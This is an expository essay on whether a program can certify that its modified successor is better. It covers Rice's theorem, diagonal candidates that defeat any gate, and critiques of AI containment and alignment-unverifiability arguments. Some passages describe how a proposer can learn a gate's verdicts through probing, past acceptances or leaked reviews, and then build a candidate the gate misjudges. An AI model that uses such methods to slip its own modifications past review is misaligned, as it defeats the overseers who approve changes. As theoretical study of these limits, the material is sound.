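# Can a program certify that its modified successor is better? Undecidability, outside data and practical tests

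## Programs, scores and undecidable questions

A self-modifying program can replace its own code with a new version. Before a replacement takes effect, someone or something has to decide whether the new version is better. A programmer can do this by reading the code and trying it out. If the process is to run without people, a second program has to take both versions as input and return a verdict, install or discard. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer, shows that no such program can always reach a verdict and always be right if the versions can be arbitrary programs and "better" depends on what they do.

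### Programs as numbers

A procedure that judges programs has to take programs as input. In 1936, Alan Turing gave each program a number so that it could serve as input. Turing's machines are abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a finite table of instructions. As Lucas describes in *The origins of the halting problem* (2021), Turing wrote the i-th state of a machine as the letter D followed by i copies of A, and the j-th symbol as D followed by j copies of C, which made the whole table one string of letters. Replacing each letter with a digit (1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D) turns the string into a number from which the machine can be recovered. For example, the second state, DAA, becomes 311.

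On a modern computer the step is shorter, because a program is already a string of bits, which can be read as a binary number. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply the same coding to AI agents in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. A trained model's stored parameters and the code that runs them form one finite string, and therefore one number.

φ_p is the function that program p computes, so φ_p(x) is the output of p on input x. If p never stops on x, φ_p(x) has no value, which is why logicians speak of partial functions. A program that halts on every input is *total*. Many program numbers stand for the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Recursive Functions* explains that, for any m, inserting instructions that add m and then subtract it changes the program but not its outputs.

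### Programs that never halt

Some programs plainly run forever. One of Lucas's examples keeps printing 0 for as long as the condition "true" holds, which is always. Other programs are much harder to judge. Barak (2019), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, gives a program of about ten lines that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. The conjecture stayed open for more than two and a half centuries after 1742. Running the program settles the question only if the program halts, because a program still running after a billion steps may halt at the next step or never.

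A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some procedure halts on every input with the right answer. It is *semi-decidable* if some procedure halts exactly when the answer is yes. Mayr (2025), in the lecture course *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, uses halting as the standard example. We can semi-decide whether program m halts on input x by running m on x and answering yes if it stops. This method cannot confirm that m runs forever on x, because no finite part of the run shows that m will never stop.

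When a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable. A program can alternate between the two procedures, running one step of each at a time. Either the question or its opposite has the answer yes, so one procedure must eventually halt, and whichever halts determines the answer. Halting is semi-decidable, so if it is undecidable, running forever cannot be semi-decidable.

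### The halting problem

Halting is undecidable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof in a paragraph. Suppose that a procedure H always halts and correctly determines whether any program m halts on any input x. We can then use H to write a program d. On input m, d runs H to check whether program m halts on its own number, m. If H outputs yes, d loops forever; if H outputs no, d halts at once. Now suppose d runs on its own number. If d halts, then H outputs yes, so d loops forever. If d does not halt, then H outputs no, so d halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H does not exist.

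Textbooks commonly credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor this argument in it. Turing designed the machines in that paper to run forever and proved other questions about them undecidable, including whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Lucas concludes that crediting Turing is a mistake, but Hamkins and Nenu think a qualified credit is reasonable because the printing and halting questions translate easily into each other.

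### Rice's theorem

The same difficulty affects nearly every question about what programs do. Stating this exactly requires distinguishing semantic properties from syntactic ones. A *semantic* property depends only on the function that a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Outputs 0 on every input" and "halts on every input that ends in 1" are semantic. A *syntactic* property, such as "contains a variable named k" or "uses a while loop", depends on how the program is written. Barak compares two small programs that double a number, and so share every semantic property, but differ in both of these syntactic ones. One has a variable k and returns 2 times k immediately, while the other has no k and counts upwards by twos in a while loop.

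Speed is not a semantic property either, since a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. Whether a program halts on a given input within 1,000 steps is decidable, because we can run it for 1,000 steps and check whether it has halted.

Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result, which Röger (2026) states in modern form in *Theory of Computer Science*. Let R be the set of all computable partial functions, and let S be any subset of R except the empty set and R itself. Then no procedure that always halts can decide, for every program p, whether φ_p, the function that p computes, belongs to S. Every semantic property that some programs have and others lack is therefore undecidable.

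The two exceptions exist because they make the question trivial. The answer is always no if S is empty and always yes if S is R. A trivial property can look substantial. Röger's example is the set of functions computable by some machine with an even number of states. Every computable function is in this set, because anyone can add an idle state to a machine with an odd number.

The proof turns a procedure that decides membership in S into a procedure that decides halting. Let Ω be the function that has no value anywhere, which a program computes by looping on every input. Suppose for now that Ω is not in S. Since S is not empty, some program g computes a function that is in S. Given any program m and input x, write a new program t that treats its own input y like this:

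1. Run m on x and discard the result.
2. If that run ends, run g on y and return the output of g.

If m halts on x, then t reaches step 2 for every y and computes the same function as g, which is in S. If m does not halt on x, then t never gets past step 1, whatever y is, so it computes Ω, which is not in S. Writing t is a mechanical edit that always finishes, and it doesn't require running t. A procedure that could always decide whether t's function is in S could therefore always decide whether m halts on x, which no procedure can do. If Ω is in S, the same argument works with a g from outside S and the answer reversed.

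The proof depends on the property being semantic. The programs t and g have different texts, but they must receive the same verdict because a semantic property ignores the text. Rice's theorem does not directly apply to non-semantic properties, which may or may not be decidable. Röger's example of an undecidable one is whether a machine passes through all of its states on every input.

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) states the theorem for sets of numbers, with each program representing the set of its outputs. Rice took this to mean that no "effective general method" extracts any information about the set from the program, although "special methods for particular functions" will exist. For example, a program without loops or recursion obviously halts, and programmers routinely prove properties of particular programs.

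Rice also showed that questions about programs' behavior can remain undecidable even when every program considered is total, meaning that it halts on every input. For example, suppose a program, on input n, runs m on x for n steps, then outputs 0 if m has halted and 1 if it has not. This program is total, but it outputs 0 for some n exactly when m halts on x, so no general procedure can tell whether such a program ever outputs 0. One can still answer a question about a total program's output on a single input by running the program until it halts.

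### Scores and gates

Applying these results to self-modification requires exact definitions. The *incumbent*, p, is the program now in use. The *candidate*, q, is a modified program that might replace it. If q is adopted, it becomes the *successor*. A *score* is a function J that measures how good a program is, and q is *better* than p when J(q) > J(p). J need not be computable. It represents what the designer cares about, whether or not anyone can measure it.

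A *gate* is a procedure that reads p and q, always halts, and answers accept or reject. Moser and colleagues, who call it a certifier, ask two things of it:

- A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that is not better: whenever it accepts q as a replacement for p, J(q) > J(p).
- A gate is *complete* if it never rejects a candidate that is better: whenever J(q) > J(p), it accepts q.

Both conditions apply to all pairs of programs, including pairs that no sensible engineer would ever write.

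A small example shows the difficulty. For any program q, let J(q) be 1 if q halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the incumbent p output 0 on input 0, so that J(p) = 0. A candidate is then better than p exactly when it outputs 1 on input 0. A program that just outputs 1 is better, while one that loops forever on input 0 or outputs 7 is not. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 when it finds one is better than p if and only if the conjecture is false.

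Either condition is easy to meet alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, because it never accepts a bad candidate, but it also never replaces the incumbent. Accepting everything makes a gate complete but gives no protection against bad candidates. A more useful gate for the incumbent in the example could run q on input 0 for up to a million steps and accept q if it outputs 1 in that time. This gate is sound for this incumbent, because it never accepts a candidate that is no better than p. But it rejects every candidate that needs more than a million steps to output 1, and any higher limit would still exclude some slower candidates that output 1.

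Without the limit, the procedure would run q on input 0 until it halts and accept if the output is 1. It would accept exactly the candidates that are better than p, so being better than this p is semi-decidable. But the procedure is not a gate, because a gate must answer on every candidate and this one would never answer on a candidate that loops.

A gate that was both sound and complete would decide whether any given candidate is better than p. With p fixed, a candidate is better exactly when it outputs 1 on input 0. This is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem rules out such a gate. Moser and colleagues also prove this directly by constructing, for any gate, a candidate that it misjudges.

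Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a self-improving program, rewrites its own code only after an internal search finds a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the obstacles an agent meets when it tries to verify a successor by proof. In practice, agents built on language models now propose changes to their own code and prompts, and a test suite or a second model determines which changes are accepted.

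## Why no gate can accept exactly the improvements

### A short proof from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete gate for the running example, in which a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 and 0 otherwise. The same argument works for any score J that depends only on what a program computes. For a fixed incumbent p, "J(q) > J(p)" is a semantic property of q alone. If at least one program scores higher than p, then some programs have this property and p lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no gate can decide the property for every q, so no gate is both sound and complete.

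Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) give a version of this argument in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They fix a passing mark θ and ask whether a program's expected performance reaches it. If some programs reach θ and others do not, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. The same argument applies to comparing candidates with an incumbent, using the incumbent's score as the mark to beat. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility theorem for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

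The proof needs only one incumbent. In the running example, p is known to score 0, but even a gate written specifically for p fails, because all the difficulty lies in evaluating the candidate.

Reducing the halting problem to the gate's task shows that every gate makes a mistake, but it does not directly produce a candidate that a given gate misjudges. Moser and colleagues construct such a candidate, which has to run the gate on the candidate's own code. They therefore first need a way for a program to obtain its own code.

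### How a program can obtain its own code

A program cannot simply contain a complete copy of its own text, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, any proper part of a finite string is shorter than the whole. A Turing machine also has no instruction for reading its own table of rules.

Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) shows that a program can obtain its own code. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, states it as follows. Let T be any program with two inputs, the first being a program's code. Then there is a program R with one input such that, for every x, running R on x gives the same result as running T on R's code and x. A mechanical procedure turns T's code into R's code. In effect, a programmer can use an instruction, "GetSelf", that fetches the code of the program being written.

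The trick is to store part of the program as quoted text and to rebuild the rest. Let B be a program that takes the text of any program M and returns the text of a longer program: "print the text of M, then run M with that text as its first input". B only has to put a print instruction in front of M. Now build R from T in three steps:

1. Let C be the program that applies B to its first input and passes the result to T, along with its second input.
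2. Let A be the program that prints the text of C.
3. Let R be A followed by C.

When R runs, A prints the text of C, and C receives it as its first input. C applies B to this text and produces "print the text of C, then run C with that text as its first input". This output describes A followed by C, which is R. T therefore receives the complete text of R, although R stores only the text of C.

Hadzilacos uses GetSelf in a program that computes factorials. The program outputs 1 on input 0; on any other input x, it fetches its own code, runs it on x − 1 and multiplies the result by x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, a program that adds its own number to its input. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Recursive Functions*, Kleene gave the theorem and its proof "with little explanation" at the end of a section in a paper that introduced a system of notations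 for ordinals.

Moser and colleagues use another standard form of the theorem. If f is a computable function that turns every program number into a program number, then some program e computes the same function as program f(e), written φ_e = φ_{f(e)}. The GetSelf form follows when f(e) is the program that runs T with e as its first input.

### The diagonal candidate

Let V be any gate, and let p be the incumbent from the running example. The *diagonal candidate* for V runs V on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

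```
program q, on any input:
    self := GetSelf
    verdict := V(p, self)
    if verdict = accept: output 0
    if verdict = reject: output 1
```

V always halts, so q always halts too. V is a fixed procedure, so it returns the same verdict inside q as it does when someone else runs it on p and q. There are two cases:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 on input 0. Hence J(q) = 0 = J(p), and V has accepted a candidate that is not better. V is not sound.
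- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 on input 0. Hence J(q) = 1 > J(p), and V has rejected a candidate that is better. V is not complete.

For example, suppose a gate accepts a candidate only if it outputs 1 within a million steps. The diagonal candidate q for this gate starts by running the gate on q, so it simulates its own run. It cannot finish within a million steps, because simulating a complete run takes at least as many steps as the run itself, and q still has to print its output afterwards. The gate therefore reaches its step limit and rejects q. After the rejection, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

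The program q is ordinary rather than paradoxical. It halts on every input, and anyone can learn its score by running it. V cannot use this method to judge p and q, because running q to the end includes running V on p and q to the end, so V would never finish.

Since q halts, the gate would still fail even if its mistakes on candidates that loop forever did not count. Sifnaios (2026) proves a more general form of this in *The gate of self-address*. No procedure that always halts can answer yes for every program that outputs 1 on input 0 and no for every program that outputs 0 on input 0, even if any answer is allowed for all other programs. The proof depends on the procedure having to halt on those other programs too. If it could run forever on them, it could run each program on input 0 and check the output.

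A programmer who discovers q could add a special case to V that accepts or rejects q correctly. But this creates a new gate, V′, which has its own diagonal candidate that runs V′ instead of V. The procedure behind the recursion theorem is mechanical, so a program can write the diagonal candidate for any gate from the gate's code.

Moser and colleagues contrast their construction with Rice's theorem, which states only that no decision procedure exists. The contrast holds for the theorem's statement, but Hadzilacos proves the theorem with the same kind of program. His program runs the supposed decision procedure on its own code, then behaves like a program without the property being tested if the answer is yes, and like one with the property if the answer is no.

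### What the proof assumes

The running example uses a very simple score, but the same argument covers many others. Let lo and hi be programs with J(lo) < J(hi), and make lo the incumbent. The diagonal candidate now runs V on lo and itself, then behaves exactly like lo if V accepts and exactly like hi if V rejects. An accepted q therefore has the score of lo and is not better, while a rejected q has the score of hi and is better. Moser and colleagues identify where each assumption enters:

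- *The score depends only on behavior.* After a rejection, q computes the same function as hi, but its text is different and it is slower, because it runs V first. If J penalized long or slow programs, q might score lower than hi and fail to be an improvement.
- *Programs attain two different scores, one higher than the other.* If every program had the same score, no candidate would ever be better and a gate that rejects everything would be both sound and complete. The same would be true of a score that sorted programs into several categories without ranking any category above another.
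- *The gate always halts.* This guarantees that q gets past its call to V and goes on to behave like lo or hi.

Without the last assumption, V can also fail by never answering on q. Then q never gets past its call to V, so in the running example it outputs nothing and scores 0. V should reject q but never does. Sifnaios proves the corresponding result for any procedure that judges whether programs output 1 on input 0. On its own diagonal candidate, the procedure wrongly says yes, wrongly says no or never answers.

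The proof assumes nothing about how V reaches its verdicts. V may run the candidate, read its text or search for proofs about it. Sifnaios's version covers procedures whose verdicts depend only on the text, such as one that sorts programs by whether their number is even. It also does not use Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern what formal systems can prove.

J can be uncomputable, and it can depend on the program's behavior on more than one input. Moser and colleagues note that J could be an agent's expected reward in a random environment over a fixed number of steps, or its success rate on a set of tasks. For expected reward, the program takes the history of the agent's actions and observations as input and outputs the next action. The diagonal candidate still works as long as J depends only on the function from histories to actions and some program scores higher than another.

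### Searching for one improvement

A self-improving system may only need to find one improvement among many proposals, not judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues define this task with two programs. A *proposer* E takes the incumbent p and a number i, always halts and outputs its i-th proposal, so it produces an endless list of candidates, possibly with repetitions. A *searcher* S takes p and the code e of a proposer, always halts and returns either one candidate from the proposer's list or "none".

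The searcher is sound if every candidate it returns is better than p. It is *weakly complete* if it never answers "none" when the list contains a better candidate. It may return any improvement on the list, not just the best one.

The rule that S must choose from the list is essential. Without it, S could always be right for the incumbent in the running example by writing and returning a program that just outputs 1.

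Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher is both sound and weakly complete for all proposers, even though the task looks easier than a gate's in two ways. First, S can skip candidates that are hard to judge. If a list contains the program that just outputs 1 along with a thousand obscure programs, S can return the simple one and leave the others unclassified. Second, S can read the proposer's code, which might reveal how the proposer makes its candidates.

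Given any searcher S, they build a proposer with one interesting candidate, followed by endless copies of the incumbent:

```
proposer E, on incumbent p and number i:
    e := GetSelf
    if i = 0: output the text of q, with e filled in
    otherwise: output p

program q, on any input:
    r := S(p, e)
    c := the first proposal of proposer e
    if r = c: output 0
    otherwise: output 1
```

E always halts, because it writes the text of q without running it. The first proposal of E is q, so q learns its own text by running the proposer. It then checks whether S chose q. S has only three possible answers when it runs on p and e:

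- If S returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not better than p. S is not sound.
- If S returns p, the only other program on the list, then S is not sound either, because p is not better than itself.
- If S answers "none", then q outputs 1. The list contained an improvement, so S is not weakly complete.

Reading the proposer's code does not help S. The code reveals exactly what q will do with each answer, and every answer is wrong.

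Rice's theorem alone does not prove this result. It covers yes-or-no questions about the function that a single program computes, whereas a searcher picks one item from a list. Several items may be correct for the same list, and S may pick different ones for two proposers that produce identical lists from different code. Because S's choices can depend on a proposer's code as well as its list, they need not define a semantic property.

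Because no gate can be both sound and complete, no searcher can be both sound and weakly complete. If such a searcher existed, we could judge any candidate q by running it on a proposer that lists only q, over and over. The searcher could only return q or answer "none". If it returned q, then q would be better, because the searcher is sound. If q were better, the searcher would have to return it, because the searcher is weakly complete. Accepting q exactly when the searcher returns it would therefore make a sound and complete gate. Searching is easier than judging when the list contains an obvious improvement, but a searcher that has to work for every proposer must also handle lists with only one candidate.

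Moser and colleagues published a formalization of both impossibility theorems in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They describe their computability techniques as classical, but they regard their formulation as new. In it, they treat self-improvement as a loop of proposals and gates and state exactly which guarantees are impossible.

### Hidden gates, gates with memory and several agents

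Keeping the gate's code secret does not make the gate both sound and complete. By the theorem, every gate misjudges some candidate, and that candidate exists whether or not anyone can find it. Secrecy can stop a particular proposer from finding it, which may be valuable in practice. A proposer without the code of V cannot write the diagonal candidate by the method above.

A gate's workings can also become less secret over time. Moser and colleagues list three ways in which a proposer can learn about a gate: testing possible candidates on it, observing which earlier ones it accepted, and reading comments or scores that leak from the review. The proposer can use this information to build a model that predicts the gate's verdicts. Such a model is weaker than a copy of the gate's code, because a candidate that does the opposite of what the predicted verdict implies is certain to defeat the gate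 only if the prediction is correct for that candidate.

Adding memory to the gate does not help either. Its verdict on the same pair of programs may then depend on earlier inputs. The verdict is V(p, q, s), where s is everything in the gate's memory when the candidate arrives. For any fixed s, this is an ordinary gate, so it misclassifies some diagonal candidate. The gate may classify that candidate correctly after its memory changes, but it then misclassifies another one.

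Many current systems divide the work among several agents. One proposes changes, another reviews them, and a third program passes messages between them and installs the changes. Moser and colleagues reduce this arrangement to the case of one program. If the rules of interaction are fixed, a single program can simulate all the agents and their messages, and its score is the score of the whole system.

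Now suppose an update replaces only the proposing agent. The simulation uses this agent only by running it on messages, so two agents that compute the same function produce the same system behavior and the same score. The score is therefore a semantic property of the agent. The proof also requires that some choice of agent gives the system a low score and another gives it a high one. This could fail if, for instance, the rest of the system ignored the agent's messages. Where the condition holds, the diagonal candidate is an agent that runs the gate on itself, then behaves like the low-scoring agent if the gate accepts and like the high-scoring one if it rejects.

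The impossibility result also applies to gates that flip coins and err with probability at most one third, but not to gates that consult people, because those are not computable procedures.

### Candidates generated independently of the gate

Moser and colleagues describe one arrangement that blocks the self-referential construction. If the proposer gets no feedback from the gate, shares no records with it and cannot model it, its candidates cannot depend on the gate's verdicts. They consider this a strong restriction that few pipelines would meet.

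Meeting the independence condition does not by itself make a sound and complete gate possible, because the proof of Rice's theorem by reduction does not require a candidate to contain the gate. For any program m and input x, let t be the program that runs m on x and then outputs 1. Anyone can write these candidates before a gate exists. In the running example, t is better than the incumbent exactly when m halts on x, so a gate that judged all such candidates correctly would solve the halting problem. Every gate misjudges infinitely many of them, because if it misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could correct it by adding a list of those exceptions.

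Independence is more useful when the candidates also come from a restricted language. In one of Sifnaios's examples, each candidate is paired with a statement of Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no general multiplication. A candidate succeeds exactly when its statement is true. A known procedure can decide whether any such statement is true, so a judge can always halt with the right answer about these candidates.

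Sifnaios then adds one instruction to the language, ASK, which returns the judge's verdict on the candidate that contains it. The extended language contains a candidate that succeeds if the verdict is failure and fails if the verdict is success. Every judge that always answers is wrong about this candidate, although the language did not have this problem before ASK was added.

The result applies to a judge that candidates can query, and a different judge may still be right about them. Suppose ASK returns the verdicts of an older judge that always halts. A new judge can compute those verdicts, substitute them for the ASK instructions, and decide what remains with the procedure for Presburger arithmetic. It is right about every candidate that queries the older judge. But if ASK is then redirected to the new judge, the diagonal candidate changes its behavior and the new judge is wrong about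 it. Sifnaios shows that repeating this process makes the verdicts on the diagonal candidate alternate forever, even though a program can compute the verdict at every stage.

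## What the theorem does and does not imply about self-improvement

The theorem alone does not imply that a program cannot reliably improve itself, or that nobody can certify that a self-modifying program will stay safe, although some writers draw these conclusions from results like it. The theorem covers all possible programs, while a self-improving system proposes only some of them, so both conclusions need a further premise about the programs the system proposes.

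### The order of the quantifiers

Every gate misjudges some candidate, but which candidate it misjudges depends on the gate. There is no candidate that every gate misjudges. For any incumbent p and candidate q, if q is better than p, a gate that accepts everything judges the pair correctly. If q is not better, a gate that rejects everything does. We may not know which of these two gates is right about the pair.

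For any finite collection of pairs, some gate is right about every pair, because it can store the verdicts in a table. This includes all pairs of programs of up to n bits, for any n. But no algorithm can produce the right table from n, since a gate could then look up the verdict on any pair, which the theorem rules out. These gates must also get longer as n grows, because the diagonal candidate for a gate contains little more than the gate's code, so a short gate fails on a fairly short program.

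*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2014) defines a program as hard for a particular halting tester if that tester gives the wrong answer, replies "I don't know" or never replies. Whether a program is hard to judge therefore depends on the tester.

The theorem is even compatible with endless, fully certified self-improvement. Let a program's score be the number it outputs on input 0, or 0 if it outputs nothing. Let a gate accept q as a replacement for p exactly when both programs are single instructions to print a number and q's number is larger. This gate is sound, and it accepts "print 2" as a replacement for "print 1", then "print 3", and so on forever. It is incomplete, because it rejects every improvement written in any other way. The example is trivial, but it shows that undecidability alone does not limit how far a program can improve under a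 sound gate.

A sound gate must still reject some improvements. How much this matters depends on which ones it rejects, and the theorem gives no information about that.

### Searching for improvements

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) cites Rice's theorem as an objection to one method of self-improvement, searching the space of all programs. Such a search has to test the programs it finds, and Yampolskiy writes that it is impossible to test any arbitrarily chosen program for a non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. This reverses the quantifiers in Rice's theorem, which rules out a single test that gives the right answer for all programs, although for each program there is some test that gives the right answer.

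Yampolskiy then grants that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem, but they still face other difficulties. If one version of a system is better at chess and another is better at poker, someone has to decide which counts as the improvement. A system may also have no good way to test for intelligence above its own level.

Rice's theorem does not rule out even a search through all programs. In Yampolskiy's description, the search considers all source code up to some size and selects code that it can prove to be an improvement. It only has to check proofs, which is a mechanical task, and it can skip any program for which it finds none, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is better. Skipping makes the search incomplete but leaves it sound. Yampolskiy's other objection, that the search would take far too much computation in practice, is more serious.

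An improver can choose which changes to evaluate. Like a human programmer, it can look for a promising change, try to show that the change works, and move on if this takes too long. It will miss some improvements but may still find many.

Replies in the online forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* give examples of programs that provably halt. One is a program that consists only of "return 0". Others are programs written in Coq, a language whose type checker accepts only programs that halt, so every program it accepts comes with a proof of halting. One commenter objects that the argument in the thread's title "proves too much", because it would imply that nobody can establish any property of any program.

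These replies do not guarantee that an improver will keep finding changes it can verify. Moser and colleagues' result about searchers implies that any sound searcher will sometimes return "none" when its list contains an improvement. Whether the process stalls depends on the improver, since a sound gate will reject all of its proposals if they are all too obscure to verify.

Whether a successor is better may be decidable for the programs a self-modifying program would actually propose, even though it is undecidable for all programs. Zhang and colleagues state their undecidability result for a program's "reachable successors" and prove that every program is reachable. But their proof of reachability uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and a rule that steps through all possible strings until it arrives at the target program. They acknowledge that a stricter evaluator would restrict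 which successors the system visits.

Zhang and colleagues write that the formal limits bound self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Their own design avoids the undecidable question by evaluating only what a program does within a fixed number of simulated steps.

Jiří Wiedermann has been credited with the claim that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement, but *A computability argument against superintelligence* (Wiedermann, 2012) makes a different argument. It models people and machines as systems that evolve while they interact with their surroundings, and asks which problems such systems can solve. Wiedermann proposes an upper bound for human-level intelligence, a class called Σ₂ that contains the halting problem and harder problems. The difficulty of some problems in this class grows faster than any computable function. Wiedermann concludes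 that even exponential growth in computing power would not enable machines to solve them or to reach superintelligence. This argument does not address whether a gate can recognize a better program. The claim that no algorithm can decide whether a modification is an improvement rests instead on Rice's theorem.

### Containing a harmful program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) make a parallel argument about safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people. For any program m and input x, we can write a program that runs m on x in isolation and then executes an instruction called HarmHumans. This program harms people exactly when m halts on x, so the procedure would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. They conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible".

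*On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues, however, argue that it also applies to one particular superintelligent program. They assume that this program can simulate any machine on any input and that its language includes HarmHumans. The inputs alone then provide infinitely many hard cases, which no finite table of verdicts can cover.

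The ability to simulate any machine does not by itself make harm undecidable. An interpreter that can run any program is harmless on every input if its language has no harmful instruction. The hard cases require a system that will carry out an arbitrary computation and then do harm if the computation ends.

Alfonseca and colleagues also reject restricting attention to programs that people can verify. They argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as its input. This may well make verification impractical, but it does not make it impossible in principle, since a program that only returns 0 is easy to verify even in a Turing-complete language, whatever input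 it receives.

The result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They require a control system to block a program when it would harm people and to allow it otherwise. In the terms used for gates, the control system must be both sound and complete. Their proof does not rule out a control system that blocks every harmful program along with some harmless ones. They write that, at best, a small but positive error rate will remain in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but their proof leaves open that all of those errors could be harmless machines judged harmful.

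The proof also assumes that control requires prediction. In its example, a monitor could run the program and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans. This would block every harmful run and no harmless one, without predicting whether m halts. Real harm is not labeled this way, and a monitor might fail to recognize it in time. That is a serious problem for containment, but it does not come from the undecidability of halting.

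Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the practical implications can be weak. People run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, confident "for all practical purposes" that they will avoid the troublesome cases. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence extends to superintelligence, but they say computability theory cannot settle the matter.

### Whether safety can survive self-modification

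Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next update. "Safe" here means having some chosen semantic property. An update rule Φ is a computable procedure that takes any program p and always returns a successor, Φ(p). The main result, Theorem 7, makes three assumptions:

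- If two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function as each other.
- A program that loops on every input is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

An update *preserves* a program's status if the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. According to Theorem 7, no algorithm can decide, for every program p, whether the update preserves p's status. By the first assumption, status preservation is a semantic property. It is non-trivial because the program that always loops has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it. It is therefore undecidable by Rice's theorem.

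In Corollary 4, Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether Φ(p) will be safe, even if we already know that p is safe. We can certify that safety will persist only once the system has stopped changing what it computes. Such a system no longer counts as general, so only "narrow" AI could be certified as permanently safe.

The corollary does not follow from the theorem. Theorem 7 covers all programs, whereas the corollary covers only programs we know to be safe, and a question that is undecidable for all programs can be easy for some of them. Gumbau Mezquita's own example of an update rule shows this. In it, "safe" means total, and the successor behaves like p on input 0 but loops on every other input. The example satisfies all three assumptions. If p is total, its successor is not, so "not preserved" is always the right answer for safe programs. If p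 is not total, neither is its successor, so the status is preserved. The only hard part is finding out whether p is total, which the corollary assumes we already know.

It is possible to certify that a system will stay safe even if it never stops changing. Suppose "safe" means never outputting a number above 100. The update rule can rewrite the program in any way, as long as the result is then wrapped in a fixed check that replaces any output above 100 with 100. Every successor is then safe, and the program's other behavior can keep changing forever.

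Theorem 7 does not apply to this rule because no program has an unsafe successor. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply to some restricted update rules, but says that such restrictions reduce the capacity for self-improvement. In this example, programs lose only the ability to output numbers above 100.

Even a rule that satisfies all three assumptions can produce a system that keeps changing and stays provably safe. Let "safe" mean halting on input 0, and define the successor of p as follows:

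- On input 0, run p. If its output is even, return it; if it is odd, loop forever.
- On any other input, run p and return its output plus 1.

A program that always outputs 1 is safe, but its successor is not, so the third assumption holds. The other two also hold. If the system instead starts with a program that always outputs 0, then after t updates the program outputs 0 on input 0 and t on every other input. It never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it is safe at every stage. Theorem 7 rules out an algorithm that works for every starting program, but a designer only needs to certify the one the system starts from.

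The output check works because it is easy to see whether a number is above 100, but no comparably simple check can determine whether advice is honest. The check also has to survive when the program rewrites itself. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their model, a self-modifying program can rewrite any region of its own code, including one that holds a safety rule. They conclude that an unconditional guarantee has to come from outside the program. The example meets this condition because the update rule attaches a fresh check at every update and the program cannot alter the rule.

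Although Gumbau Mezquita argues otherwise, certifying each new version separately can guarantee that safety persists if a gate can refuse updates. Suppose the first program is safe, and a fixed gate examines each candidate before it runs and accepts only safe ones. Then, by induction, every program the system adopts is safe, though the gate will reject some safe candidates. The problem is harder when the system can also replace the gate, as in the Gödel machine.

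Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. According to this argument, a supervisor able to audit a general AI must also be a general AI, so its reliability cannot be certified, and adding another supervisor repeats the problem. The proof assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself under a rule that satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 7. A supervisor with fixed code has no next modification to certify, so the endless regress does not apply to it. By the original theorem, it still cannot be sound and complete for all programs.

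Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the results do not show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe, and calls it an empirical question whether a particular system will ever go wrong in the way the results allow.

### How common the hard cases are

Undecidability might hardly matter in practice if hard cases were extremely rare. A result in *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) seems to suggest that they are. It applies to Turing machines whose tape has a left end and extends forever to the right. If a machine's head moves off the left end, the machine stops working, but this does not count as halting. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that an algorithm can decide halting for a share of the n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

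The algorithm runs a machine for up to n steps and checks whether the machine halts or falls off the tape before repeating a state. If neither happens, the algorithm gives no answer.

It works because almost all of these machines fall off the left end of the tape before they halt or repeat a state. When n is large, the first steps of a randomly chosen machine nearly always lead to states it has not visited before. Half of the possible instructions for a new state move the head left and half move it right, so the head behaves as if a coin toss determined each move. Such a walk eventually steps off the left end with probability one.

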